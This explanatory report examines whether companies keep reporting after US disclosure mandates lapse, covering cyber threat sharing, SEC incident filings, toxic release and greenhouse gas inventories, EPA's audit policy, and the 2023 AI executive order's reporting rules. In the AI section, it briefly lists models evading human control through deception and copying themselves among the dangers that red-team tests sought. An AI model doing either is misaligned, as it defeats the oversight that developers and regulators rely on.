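CNAS cites the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000 as an example of the earlier problem. An information-sharing group for financial companies learned of the virus hours before the government did, but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus reached an estimated 10 per cent of internet-connected devices. The episode fits the argument that legal fears kept companies quiet, though the group may have had other reasons for not alerting the agencies.

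An indicator usually contains less damaging information about a company than an incident report does. A company can share the address of a malicious website without revealing that attackers got into its own systems. Companies that keep sharing indicators without legal protection might still refuse to report their own breaches.

Congress passed a separate law in 2022 requiring companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments. The duty can't begin until CISA, the agency that ran the chemical programme, issues a detailed rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline, and the White House has been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). This broader federal duty had therefore not started during either lapse of the 2015 Act.

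### Two lapses and three short extensions

Congress set the 2015 Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025 as a government shutdown began. Congress restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days, until the president signed a spending bill on 3 February that extended it to 30 September, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a third extension moved the expiry date to 11 December. As of early December 2026, the protections are still in force.

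Few in Congress oppose the Act itself. Paul told Roll Call that he would support a long-term renewal if it included his amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Gary Peters, the Democrat who also tried to save the chemical programme, has sponsored two bills to extend the Act to 2035, and the House has put the same extension into its version of the annual defence bill. Banks, utilities and other industries want the final bill to keep it (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

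During the first lapse, companies had reason to expect the protections to return, just as hospitals had reason to expect a new mandate when Covid reporting became voluntary. One of Peters's bills would have applied the protections retroactively to anything companies shared while the Act was out of force. A company that expected such a clause had less to fear from continuing to share. A six-week lapse with renewal in sight is therefore a milder test than permanent expiry would be.

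### The forecast and the available counts

The most alarming forecast was that expiry would cause "maybe an 80 to 90 percent reduction in cyber threat information flows". CNAS attributes it to one unnamed legislative staffer and gives no supporting calculation. CNAS itself expected a sharp decline but thought some sharing would continue under existing contracts and industry arrangements.

No one has published a count of sharing during either lapse that could be used to check the forecast. The evidence consists of predictions, lawyers' advice and the impressions of people in the industry.

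*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, has the best official figures, which run through the end of 2024. It covers Automated Indicator Sharing, a free CISA service that passes cyber threat indicators between computers in real time. Participants include federal agencies, companies and industry groups.

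| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The volume of shared indicators fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, while the Act was fully in force. That is a larger drop than the staffer predicted. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*, the main reason was that one federal agency stopped sharing because of security concerns. That agency had been supplying about nine million indicators.

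The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided, with one cybersecurity company that joined in March contributing more than eight million of the year's 10.3 million indicators. If only that company had left, the total would have fallen by almost 80 per cent. So even if an official count showed that sharing collapsed in October 2025, it would be weak evidence about the lapse's effect unless it also showed who had stopped sharing.

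The number of participants, which is harder for one contributor to distort, fell by about two-thirds between 2020 and 2024. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep them. Legal protection evidently wasn't enough to keep organisations in the system. The inspector general also asked 135 participants for their views. Only ten replied, all of them private, and they found the service useful.

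Internet Governance Project's *Don't Renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026) cites the service's decline as a reason to let the Act lapse, but the service is only one channel for sharing. IT-ISAC, a centre where technology companies share information about threats, argues that the number of indicators matters less than whether they help other companies defend themselves. It also reports that sharing has grown substantially in amount and quality since 2015. IT-ISAC has an interest in keeping the Act, and its statement gives no count to support the reported growth. Its objection to relying on the number of indicators is still reasonable, since one timely warning can be more useful than many old web addresses.

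CISA kept its service for sharing cyber threat indicators open, unlike its chemical reporting portal, so companies could still send indicators if they wanted to. It had told the inspector general that it had no near-term plan to close the service even if the Act expired, though officials expected the volume to drop. The Congressional Research Service noted that the department had begun building the system under other legal powers.

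Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* advised that sharing threat intelligence was still legal but carried more legal and reputational risk, especially between private companies. After the February extension, Davis Wright Tremaine told clients to review their sharing agreements and look for other legal grounds for sharing. Neither firm told companies to stop sharing. A company with a contract that already covered sharing could follow this advice and continue, but one that was about to start might decide to wait.

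That matches the experience of Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group whose members share information about attacks. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that there had not been "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more. This is one person's impression of a year in which the protections were in force most of the time. It carries some weight because Daniel supports renewal and in March co-wrote the CNAS article predicting a sharp decline if the Act lapsed.

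Other changes would complicate even a good count. Daniel said that CISA was sending fewer alerts because it had less money and fewer staff. According to FDD (2026), the government had also lost a separate arrangement that protected joint meetings between officials and several companies, and by February 2026 it had not confirmed that the replacement would offer the same protection. Starks (2026) reported in *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information* that Brett Leatherman, the FBI's cyber chief, worried in September that companies were sharing too little and misunderstood what the bureau did with their data. The Act was in force at the time, so companies' reluctance had causes other than its absence. Experts GAO consulted for a November report said that uncertainty over liability is also making companies reluctant to share information about AI tools.

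### The broadband breach rule Congress cancelled in 2017

In October 2016, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet companies, adopted privacy rules for broadband providers that included a duty to report data breaches. Most of the public argument was about a different provision, which barred providers from using customers' browsing histories for advertising without permission. Under the breach provision, a provider had to tell affected customers within 30 days of determining that a breach had occurred. If the breach affected at least 5,000 customers, the provider also had to tell the FCC, the FBI and the Secret Service within seven business days. It did not have to notify anyone if it reasonably concluded that harm was unlikely.

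Congress cancelled the rules the following spring under the Congressional Review Act. The Act lets Congress overturn a recent regulation by simple majorities, and bars the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form unless a new law allows it. The Senate voted 50 to 48 and the House 215 to 205, and President Trump signed the resolution on 3 April 2017.

The breach rule was not due to take effect until June at the earliest, so no provider ever reported under it and there is no retention rate to calculate. The case can show only whether companies voluntarily made the reports that the rule would have required.

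Providers had already offered a substitute. In January 2017, while they were trying to get the rules changed, AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and other companies published privacy principles with their trade associations. They promised to keep notifying customers of breaches as appropriate and to comply with state breach laws, which they had to do anyway. Each company could decide what notice was appropriate, and none promised to report breaches to the FCC.

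State breach laws remained a large mandate. California's was the first, taking effect in 2003. Almost every state had one by the time Congress voted, and Alabama passed the last in 2018. These laws typically require a company to tell residents when someone steals their names along with sensitive details such as Social Security or bank account numbers. Many also require notice to the state's attorney general. A provider with customers across the country had to follow dozens of these laws, so it needed a national system for sending notices regardless of what the FCC did.

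Suppose a provider has 20 breaches, and state laws require it to notify customers of 15. The FCC rule would have covered all 20. After Congress cancels the rule, the provider discloses the 15 it must and one of the other five. Its voluntary disclosure rate is 20 per cent, but a researcher who finds the 16 notices might conclude that it is still disclosing 80 per cent of its breaches. To find the lower figure, the researcher would have to know about the four undisclosed breaches.

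Reporting gaps were most likely for information that the FCC protected but most state laws did not, such as browsing history. A provider that lost only this kind of data might have had no duty to tell anyone. Customers would rarely have found out otherwise, since stolen browsing history doesn't lead to a strange charge on a bank statement.

In December 2023, the FCC extended its 2007 rule on breaches of telephone records to other personal information that telephone companies hold about their customers. It also added itself to the agencies that companies had to notify. The expanded rule did not cover internet access as such. Telephone and broadband associations sued, arguing among other things that Congress had forbidden the FCC to bring back a breach rule so similar to the one Congress had cancelled.

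The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the new rule in August 2025 by two votes to one. The majority compared it with the 2016 rules as a whole, of which the breach provisions had been a small part, and decided that it was not substantially the same. On this reading, an agency can bring back one part of a cancelled package, so a company has some reason to keep its reporting system working even after Congress cancels its duty to report.

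### The SEC's duty to disclose material incidents

The SEC, the American securities regulator, still requires listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents, but some of those companies want the requirement withdrawn. Since 18 December 2023, they have had to disclose an incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They report it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing major events between regular reports.

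Before December 2023, companies could announce a cyber incident under Item 8.01 of the same form, a general heading for news that investors may want. SEC guidance from 2011 and 2018 explained how the ordinary disclosure rules applied to cyber risks and incidents. Cyber incidents had no heading of their own, which makes these earlier announcements harder to count. The counts below start with the rule or later, so they can't show whether the rule led companies to disclose more.

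At first, some companies used Item 1.05 to report incidents that they did not expect to have a material effect. On 21 May 2024 a senior SEC official asked them to report such incidents, and any they were still assessing, under Item 8.01 instead, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity*. The official wanted to avoid confusing investors without discouraging voluntary disclosure. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year, notes that Item 1.05 does not expressly prohibit voluntary filings.

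Many companies switched to reporting cyber incidents under Item 8.01. *Cyber Disclosure* (2025) and ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) both repeat Debevoise's counts, and Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) gives another law firm's count.

| Count | Companies using Item 1.05 (compulsory) | Companies using Item 8.01 (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Debevoise, to February 2025 | 26 | 28, after the May 2024 statement |
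| Greenberg Traurig, April 2024 to February 2025 | 15 | 26 |
| Debevoise, to May 2026 | 29 | 50 |

If Debevoise counted the same way both times, only three more companies used the compulsory heading, Item 1.05, in the fifteen months to May 2026, while about 22 more used the voluntary one. The exact totals are uncertain, because *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), a study of share prices, used a sample of 54 companies that had filed under Item 1.05, almost twice as many as Debevoise had counted by May 2026.

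Even the higher figure is small for a country with thousands of listed companies. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found far fewer filings than the growth in attacks would suggest, and little detail in them. Greenberg Traurig, writing in the same month, saw more detail in recent disclosures. Companies decide whether an incident is material, so they have some control over whether they must report it. The filings can't show whether the numbers are low because few incidents were serious or because companies set a high threshold for materiality.

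Five banking and securities associations asked the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05, and repeated the request in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). They object that the four-day deadline for public disclosure is too short, because a company may have to describe an attack while it is still going on, which alerts other criminals and gives investors unreliable information. Criminals have also threatened to report victims to the SEC unless they pay a ransom. The associations say banks already face at least ten confidential federal requirements to report cyber incidents, so regulators would still hear about attacks on banks if the public duty ended. Companies in less regulated industries have fewer confidential reporting requirements.

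The associations also cite the filing counts as evidence that companies will tell investors about incidents without a special rule. Filings under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025, while voluntary ones rose to about 50. But companies made those voluntary filings while the mandate was in force. A company that has just found a breach may not know whether it is material, and announcing it early under Item 8.01 protects the company from later accusations that it hid the problem. If the SEC rescinded Item 1.05, companies would lose part of that motive. The general ban on misleading investors would still apply, and state laws would still require many companies to notify customers, which tends to make a breach public.

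ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that most incidents first disclosed voluntarily were never later found to be material. Companies were therefore often disclosing incidents that Item 1.05 did not require them to report. These incidents were the least likely to alarm investors, so the filings are little evidence of how companies would handle a serious breach if disclosure were optional.

In their letter, the associations ask the SEC, if it keeps the duty, to state explicitly that the existing legal protection for forecasts also covers companies' statements about an incident's likely scope and effects. Companies' first estimates are often wrong, and shareholders can sue over them.

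The SEC has proposed cutting other disclosure requirements. After its proposal for half-yearly reports, it proposed in November 2026 to reduce disclosure of executives' pay, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*. The request to rescind Item 1.05 had apparently not become a formal proposal by the end of that month.

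## Pollution inventories and self-reported environmental violations

In December 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed thousands of factories to replace detailed annual reports on toxic chemicals with a short certificate, though they could still file the detailed reports. The filing system, deadline and recipient stayed the same. Factories that chose the certificate still had to submit it, so researchers can tell which ones stopped giving details. Few withdrawals leave such a good record. By contrast, no provider ever reported under the broadband breach rule that Congress cancelled, and auditors could not use what remained of the chemical security files.

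### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984, a leak of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, killed thousands of people around a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. A month later, Americans learned of at least 28 earlier leaks of the chemical at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. Another leak there in 1985 sent dozens of people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 by passing a law that created the Toxics Release Inventory, according to GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007).

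The inventory then covered 581 chemicals and 30 groups of related chemicals. A facility that made or used more than a threshold amount of any of them had to report on it every year to EPA and to its state, and EPA put the figures online. On Form R, the detailed report, the facility gives the pounds of the chemical it released into the air, water and ground, sent elsewhere, and recycled or treated. On Form A, the short report, the facility identifies itself and the chemical and certifies that the amounts were small enough to omit.

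EPA had accepted Form A since 1995 for amounts up to 500 pounds, but not for chemicals such as lead, mercury and dioxins, which persist in the environment and build up in the body. Under the 2006 rule, a facility could use Form A for an ordinary chemical if it managed no more than 5,000 pounds of waste in total and released no more than 2,000 pounds of that. According to EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule*, it could also use the form for persistent chemicals, except dioxins, if it released none and recycled, treated or burned for energy no more than 500 pounds. The new limits applied to reports covering 2006 and later years.

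The White House budget office had been pressing EPA to cut paperwork, especially for small firms. An EPA working group had dropped the idea of a higher limit for ordinary chemicals because it would damage the inventory. Senior managers revived the idea in mid-2006 at the budget office's direction, and EPA hurried to finish the rule by the end of the year without completing the economic analysis. Most public comments opposed the rule, and its critics included the attorneys general of 12 states and EPA's Science Advisory Board.

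EPA and GAO disagreed about how much information the public could lose.

| Measure | Possible loss | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds of chemicals covered by detailed reports, nationally | Less than 1% | EPA |
| Detailed reports | More than 22,000 of nearly 79,000 (28%) | GAO |
| Detailed reports in the worst-affected states | Up to a third | GAO |
| Facilities giving no quantities for any chemical | Up to 3,565 | GAO |

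Both estimates can be right because a few very large mines, power stations and chemical works dominate the national total. If 22,000 reports each covered the maximum release of 2,000 pounds, they would add up to 44 million pounds, about 1 per cent of the roughly 4.3 billion pounds that facilities reported for 2005. But people use the inventory to look up nearby plants, and if a plant is small, the rule could remove the only figure they had for it. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey were among the states that stood to lose up to a third of their detailed reports.

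GAO's forecast counted every 2005 report that would qualify for the short form. No facility had to switch, so its figures are an upper limit on the loss. The retention rate would be the share of facilities with 2005 releases between the old and new limits that still filed Form R for 2006. Calculating it requires the 2005 figures because a certificate doesn't show whether the facility would also have qualified under the old limit.

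The argument over the rule relied on forecasts, and neither EPA's nor GAO's estimate shows how many facilities switched or which ones. EPA estimated that the rule would save industry about $6 million a year, or roughly $270 for each of GAO's 22,000 reports. GAO thought the saving was about 25 per cent lower, or some $200 a report. The saving is small partly because a facility has to estimate its releases before it can certify that they were less than 2,000 pounds, and filling in the longer form then takes little extra work.

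A facility had to weigh this saving against the effect of publishing how much it had released. Local campaigners used the inventory to find out what nearby plants were releasing, and some investment companies used it to choose socially responsible investments. If these readers assumed that any plant using the short form had released close to the limit, a plant that had released 100 pounds would file the full Form R so that it wasn't mistaken for one that had released 1,900. The plants closest to the limit would be the first to switch to the short form. If readers ignored which form a plant filed, even a saving of $200 would be enough reason to use the short one. The unraveling argument therefore predicts that, among facilities eligible for the short form, those that kept filing Form R released less on average than those that switched. This prediction could be tested with the 2006 and 2007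 reports.

State fees gave some facilities another reason to continue reporting. Every report goes to the state as well as to EPA, and some states used the reported quantities to set facilities' fees. Facilities in those states might still have to supply their figures in some form, so a high retention rate there would be weak evidence of their willingness to disclose.

GAO recommended that EPA evaluate the costs and benefits of the change more fully. When EPA refused, GAO suggested that Congress consider reversing the rule. Congress reversed it in a March 2009 spending law, and EPA applied the old limits to reports on 2008, which were due that July. The relaxation therefore covered only two years of reports. Opposition from a dozen states also gave companies reason to expect a reversal, but this would have kept few of them filing, because the form takes only a few hours and is easy to resume.

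### The greenhouse gas proposal

The much larger Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program collects annual emissions data from more than 8,000 reporters (EPA, 2025) in 47 source categories, including power stations, refineries and fuel suppliers. In September 2025, EPA proposed to permanently end the reporting requirement for 46 of these categories and to treat oil and gas separately.

The exception exists because a 2022 law ordered EPA to charge oil and gas companies for excess methane, using the figures they report. In March 2025 President Trump signed a resolution cancelling EPA's rule for collecting the charge, and in July he signed a tax and spending law that postponed the charge until 2034. EPA proposed to suspend reporting by most of the industry until the same year. It would permanently end reporting only for local natural gas distribution networks, according to EPA in the Federal Register.

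The greenhouse gas reporting mandate had not ended by the autumn of 2026. EPA had proposed making 2024 the last year companies had to report on, but in February 2026 it changed only the deadline for 2025 figures, moving it from 31 March to 30 October (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). Chemnick (2026), in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, reported that EPA said it would finalise the repeal by October. In the summer EPA added an item to its agenda that looked like a further postponement. Jones (2026), in *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift*, reported that the repeal was still a proposal on 13 October.

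No one therefore knows yet what share of companies will keep reporting, and the delay makes that share harder to measure. When EPA published its proposal, companies had already collected more than eight months of data for 2025. If they publish those figures voluntarily after a repeal, they will be finishing work they began under the mandate, as many British employers were when the government suspended pay gap reporting in March 2020. Figures for 2027 or 2028 would be much better evidence of whether companies keep reporting without a mandate.

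### What companies asked for

Many businesses asked EPA to keep the programme, at least in part. The environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond describes their reasons in *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. Some need the figures to comply with foreign laws, such as a 2024 European Union regulation that requires importers of oil and gas to report how producers measure their methane. Some use the figures to show customers that American products involve lower emissions than competing ones. Foreign buyers find a figure calculated by an official method and filed with a government agency more convincing than one from a company's own brochure.

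The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) had asked for the delay to the greenhouse gas reporting deadline. NAM's *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future* reported that the delay would affect about 8,200 entities. A trade group can support a later deadline and still want the programme to survive, so we can't infer from the request what its members would do after a repeal.

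Oil and gas companies were among those that publicly defended the programme. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that they were privately trying to weaken its methane rules, citing records that the National Security Archive, a research group, obtained under freedom of information law. The Biden administration had revised how companies must calculate methane emissions, and the industry expected the new method to produce higher figures. At a 2023 trade group meeting, an energy analyst called the revision a "major PR headache".

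Industry consultants disagreed about how much the revised rule would increase reported methane emissions. One predicted in 2025 that some companies would report four to ten times as much methane as before. In the spring of 2026, another put the increase at roughly 16 per cent. The gas producer EQT cited the rule as one reason its reported methane emissions rose in 2025. These companies wanted to keep the reports but drop the calculations that made them look worse. Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication at George Mason University, told Santarsiero that oil and gas executives will always prefer weak rules they already follow to no rules at all, because opposing every rule would show they were untrustworthy.

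Counting reports would not show this kind of change. If EPA kept the programme but restored the old method, every oil and gas company might keep reporting while much of the methane that the new method had revealed disappeared from the figures, as sales and earnings did from British quarterly statements.

Companies that ask the government to keep a mandate also have not promised to report without one. Under a common rule, a company knows that its competitors must publish figures calculated in the same way. Without the rule, competitors may withhold their figures or calculate them more generously, and the company would have to decide whether to publish its own. The comments to EPA are good evidence that the data have value to the companies that supply them, which was not true of hospitals' Covid counts, but they are weaker evidence that any particular company would keep publishing alone.

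### State laws that would still require the figures

Many facilities would still have to report to their state. At least nine state programmes draw on the federal calculation rules, known as Part 98. Beveridge & Diamond explain that the future of these programmes depends on how each state refers to those rules.

| How the state uses the federal rules | States | Likely effect of a federal repeal |
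|---|---|---|
| Adopts a dated version, or has other protection | California, Colorado, New York, Oregon, Washington | Duty continues |
| Refers to them without fixing a version | Maryland, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey | Parts of the state rules could become obsolete |
| Treats them as guidance | Hawaii, Maine | Companies lose a reference for their calculations |
| Has separate rules | New Mexico | Duty continues |

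New York adopted its programme in December 2025, partly to protect itself against the loss of federal reports. Facilities there must file their first reports, covering 2026 emissions, in June 2027. Iowa and Missouri have sued to overturn the rule.

No state can make up for the loss of national data, because a state can generally require reports only from companies with enough of a connection to it. Texas and Louisiana, which have many of the country's refineries and chemical plants, are not on the law firm's list of states with their own programmes. If EPA repeals the federal duty, researchers could use this gap to compare refineries in Texas, which could stop reporting, with those in California, which would still have to report.

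State figures may also be hard to combine. To add methane to carbon dioxide, a regulator multiplies each tonne of methane by a number that reflects how much more heat it traps. The federal programme measures this over 100 years and New York over 20. Because methane breaks down within a couple of decades, it counts for much more over the shorter period. A plant that emits 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1,000 tonnes of methane would report 78,000 tonnes with a typical 100-year multiplier of 28, but 134,000 with a 20-year multiplier of 84. Unless state totals are converted to the same period before they are added up, some of the apparent differences in pollution will come only from the choice of multiplier.

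A state may depend on the federal government's reporting tools as well as its rules. Colorado's regulation adopts a fixed version of Part 98, so federal changes to the rule don't remove the state's legal duty to report. But Colorado relied on EPA's electronic reporting tool, which was out of date for most reporters by 2026. The state had to accept reports after its March deadline while it designed its own forms, and by July it had finished only the one for electric utilities. CISA closed its chemical reporting portal deliberately, while EPA failed to keep its tool current, but in both cases companies lost their usual means of filing.

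A 2023 California law requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their company-wide emissions. In June 2026 the state's air regulator postponed the first deadline by three months, to 10 November (Johnson 2026, *California delays emissions reporting deadline by 3 months*). A company-wide total covers operations in states that have no reporting law of their own, including Texas. Unlike the federal programme's data, though, it doesn't show the neighbours of a Houston refinery what that refinery emitted.

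Companies that claim the federal tax credit for storing carbon dioxide underground have relied on monitoring plans that EPA approves under the greenhouse gas programme. If EPA stopped approving these plans and nothing replaced its role, the companies would still have a financial reason to produce the data, but they would need someone else to approve their plans.

EPA has meanwhile done less with the reports it receives. It used companies' reports to help compile a national greenhouse gas inventory, but it failed to release the inventory two years in a row, according to Lyon (2026), in *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas*, a post for the Environmental Defense Fund. A research centre at the University of Maryland produced its own inventory. A university can analyse data the government has already collected but has no power to make companies report new data.

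### The Audit Policy

Most emissions that companies report to a pollution inventory are legal because they are within permit limits. Companies also disclose violations of environmental law to EPA under its Audit Policy, which dates from 1995. A company that finds its own violation, reports it to EPA and fixes it can avoid most or all of the penalty. Many of these disclosures concern missed paperwork, including reports owed to the Toxics Release Inventory.

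The current version, from 2000, sets nine conditions:

1. The company found the violation through an audit or a regular system for checking compliance.
2. No law, permit or settlement required the monitoring that revealed it.
3. The company told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovering it.
4. The company came forward before an inspection, a lawsuit or a whistleblower was likely to expose the violation.
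5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days.
6. It took steps to stop the violation from happening again.
7. It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site in the previous three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the previous five.
8. The violation did no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not break an existing order or settlement.
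9. The company cooperated with EPA.

EPA's penalties have one part based on how serious the violation was and another that recovers whatever the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine conditions pays nothing for seriousness. If it meets all but the first, for example, because an employee noticed the problem by chance, it pays a quarter of that part. In either case, EPA can recover the savings so that the company does not profit from delaying an expensive repair.

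The policy legally protects companies that report, like the shield for companies that share cyber threat indicators, but it protects them from a penalty that EPA itself would impose. Its value to a company therefore depends on how likely EPA is to impose that penalty. A company might face a $200,000 penalty if EPA discovers a violation. If the company reports the violation and EPA waives the penalty, the company must still spend $15,000 on lawyers and on repairs it could otherwise have put off.

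| Chance that EPA finds the violation | Expected penalty for staying silent | Company's choice if confessing costs $15,000 | Company's choice if confessing costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $40,000 | Confesses | Confesses |
| 10% | $20,000 | Confesses | Confesses |
| 5% | $10,000 | Stays silent | Confesses |
| 0% | $0 | Stays silent | Stays silent |

Without the policy, reporting its own violation would cost a company $215,000, and a company that cared only about money would never do it, however often it was inspected. Under the policy, the decision depends on the risk of discovery. EPA can make up for weaker enforcement, up to a point, by reducing the cost of reporting. But if a company expects no penalty for staying silent, even complete forgiveness gives it no reason to report, and any cost of reporting will deter it.

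Withdrawing a reporting mandate also removes the need to disclose failures to report. If EPA ends mandatory greenhouse gas reporting for refineries, a refinery that submits no data for 2027 has broken no rule, so it has no violation to disclose.

### Disclosure after inspections

Jodi Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, built a data set of disclosures under the Audit Policy to test whether enforcement leads companies to report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently targeted them with any of several enforcement measures. They were also more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported. The results fit the calculation above, in which a company confesses only if it faces both a threat and an offer of leniency.

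Another possible explanation for the finding is that inspectors tend to visit plants they suspect, and plants with many violations have more to disclose. The policy's fourth condition rules out the simplest version of this, because a company gets no credit for disclosing what an inspector has already found or is about to find. But a visit could also lead managers to search their own records more carefully and find problems they had not known about. Enforcement would then still be causing the disclosures, through better self-inspection as well as fear.

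*Self-policing regulation*, a note by the Australian law firm Bright Law, contrasts the American policy with Australia's rules for financial services, which make it an offence for a firm not to report its own breaches. Under such a duty, a firm that stays silent can be penalised for failing to report as well as for the breach. The duty also depends on enforcement, because a firm that expects nobody to find the breach will also expect nobody to notice that it failed to report it.

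Companies that report their own violations may face fewer inspections as well as a smaller penalty. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators took self-reporting as a sign that a company was policing itself well and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere. The regulators appear to have judged correctly, because companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance. This second benefit also shrinks as enforcement weakens, because a plant that is already unlikely to be inspected gains little from a promise of fewer inspections.

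Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes research by Short that found better compliance among firms that had promised to police themselves, but only under certain conditions. In that work, which covered plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants with poor records were less likely to do so, as were plants that had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. A direct threat may lead a company to report its violations without changing how it behaves afterwards, whereas regular inspections seem to help with both.

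### Disclosures when enforcement is weak

Self-reported violations have not consistently fallen when EPA carried out fewer inspections, although they should if disclosure depends on the threat of being caught. EPA's enforcement results for fiscal year 2018 recorded disclosures covering more than 1,500 facilities, well up on the year before. EPA was making about 10,000 inspections a year by then, roughly half as many as at the start of the decade.

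Over the same period, it had become cheaper for companies to report their own violations. In late 2015 EPA opened an online system that handles simple paperwork violations almost automatically. EPA also offers easier terms to companies that have just bought a facility and want to resolve the previous owner's violations. A single buyer of a chain of gas wells or warehouses can add hundreds of facilities to the total, just as one cybersecurity company supplied most of the threat indicators shared in 2024. In the table above, a company with a 5 per cent chance of being discovered reports itself when the cost of doing so falls from $15,000 to $5,000, so the total can rise even though the threat of enforcement has weakened.

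The 2018 figures therefore count against the simple claim that disclosures rise and fall with inspections. They don't show that companies would disclose violations without any threat of being caught, since EPA was still making thousands of inspections, and state inspectors, whistleblowers and private lawsuits could also expose a violation. Disclosures can also rise because companies break the law more often. Short and Toffel's evidence is more informative about the effect of the threat of being caught, because it compares facilities that had recently felt that threat with facilities that had not.

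A company also acts on its own guess about the risk of discovery, which may be years out of date. Standard models of self-reporting assume that companies know how good the regulator is at catching false reports. Maciej Kotowski and two co-authors dropped that assumption in a Harvard working paper. In their model, a regulator that is bad at auditing can imitate a good one, and companies that can't tell the difference comply anyway. They also found that the share of audits that uncover a violation does not show how effective a regulator is.

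On this account, companies could keep disclosing for some time after an agency quietly cuts its inspections, until they notice that nobody has visited them or their competitors. If the agency publicly announces that it will not enforce a rule, disclosures should fall much faster, because every company learns at once that it can safely stay silent.

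## The 2023 AI executive order and the reports it required

The US government's reporting mandate for AI developers was much smaller than its pollution programmes. It applied to at most 15 companies, by the government's estimate, and lasted less than 15 months. President Biden created it in Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it without one.

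### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that they intended to. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers set during training. The model also had to be good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to become good at them. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model that met the definition was still covered if the company added safeguards.

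These companies had to report on three subjects:

1. Their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from attackers.
2. Who owned and held the model weights (the parameters of a trained model), and how the company guarded them against theft.
3. The results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

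The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not expressly require companies to run tests. A company that had never checked whether its model could help make a weapon had no result to report, so the mandate only partly solved the problem Dye raised, that firms may not have the information.

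The section did not require incident reports either. Commerce might have learned of a theft of model weights by asking about security, but companies had no separate duty to report a theft when it happened.

Companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they were training a model.

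Commerce was supposed to define which models and computing clusters the reporting duty covered, and to update the definition regularly. Until it did, the compute thresholds in the order applied. Commerce proposed changing them slightly in September 2024.

| | Threshold in the order | Commerce's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
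| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second | More than 10²⁰ operations a second, with links faster than 300 gigabits a second, not necessarily in one place |

The general reporting threshold is 10^26 computing operations used in training. The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower, presumably because even a fairly small specialised model could help someone design a pathogen.

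### Estimating training compute

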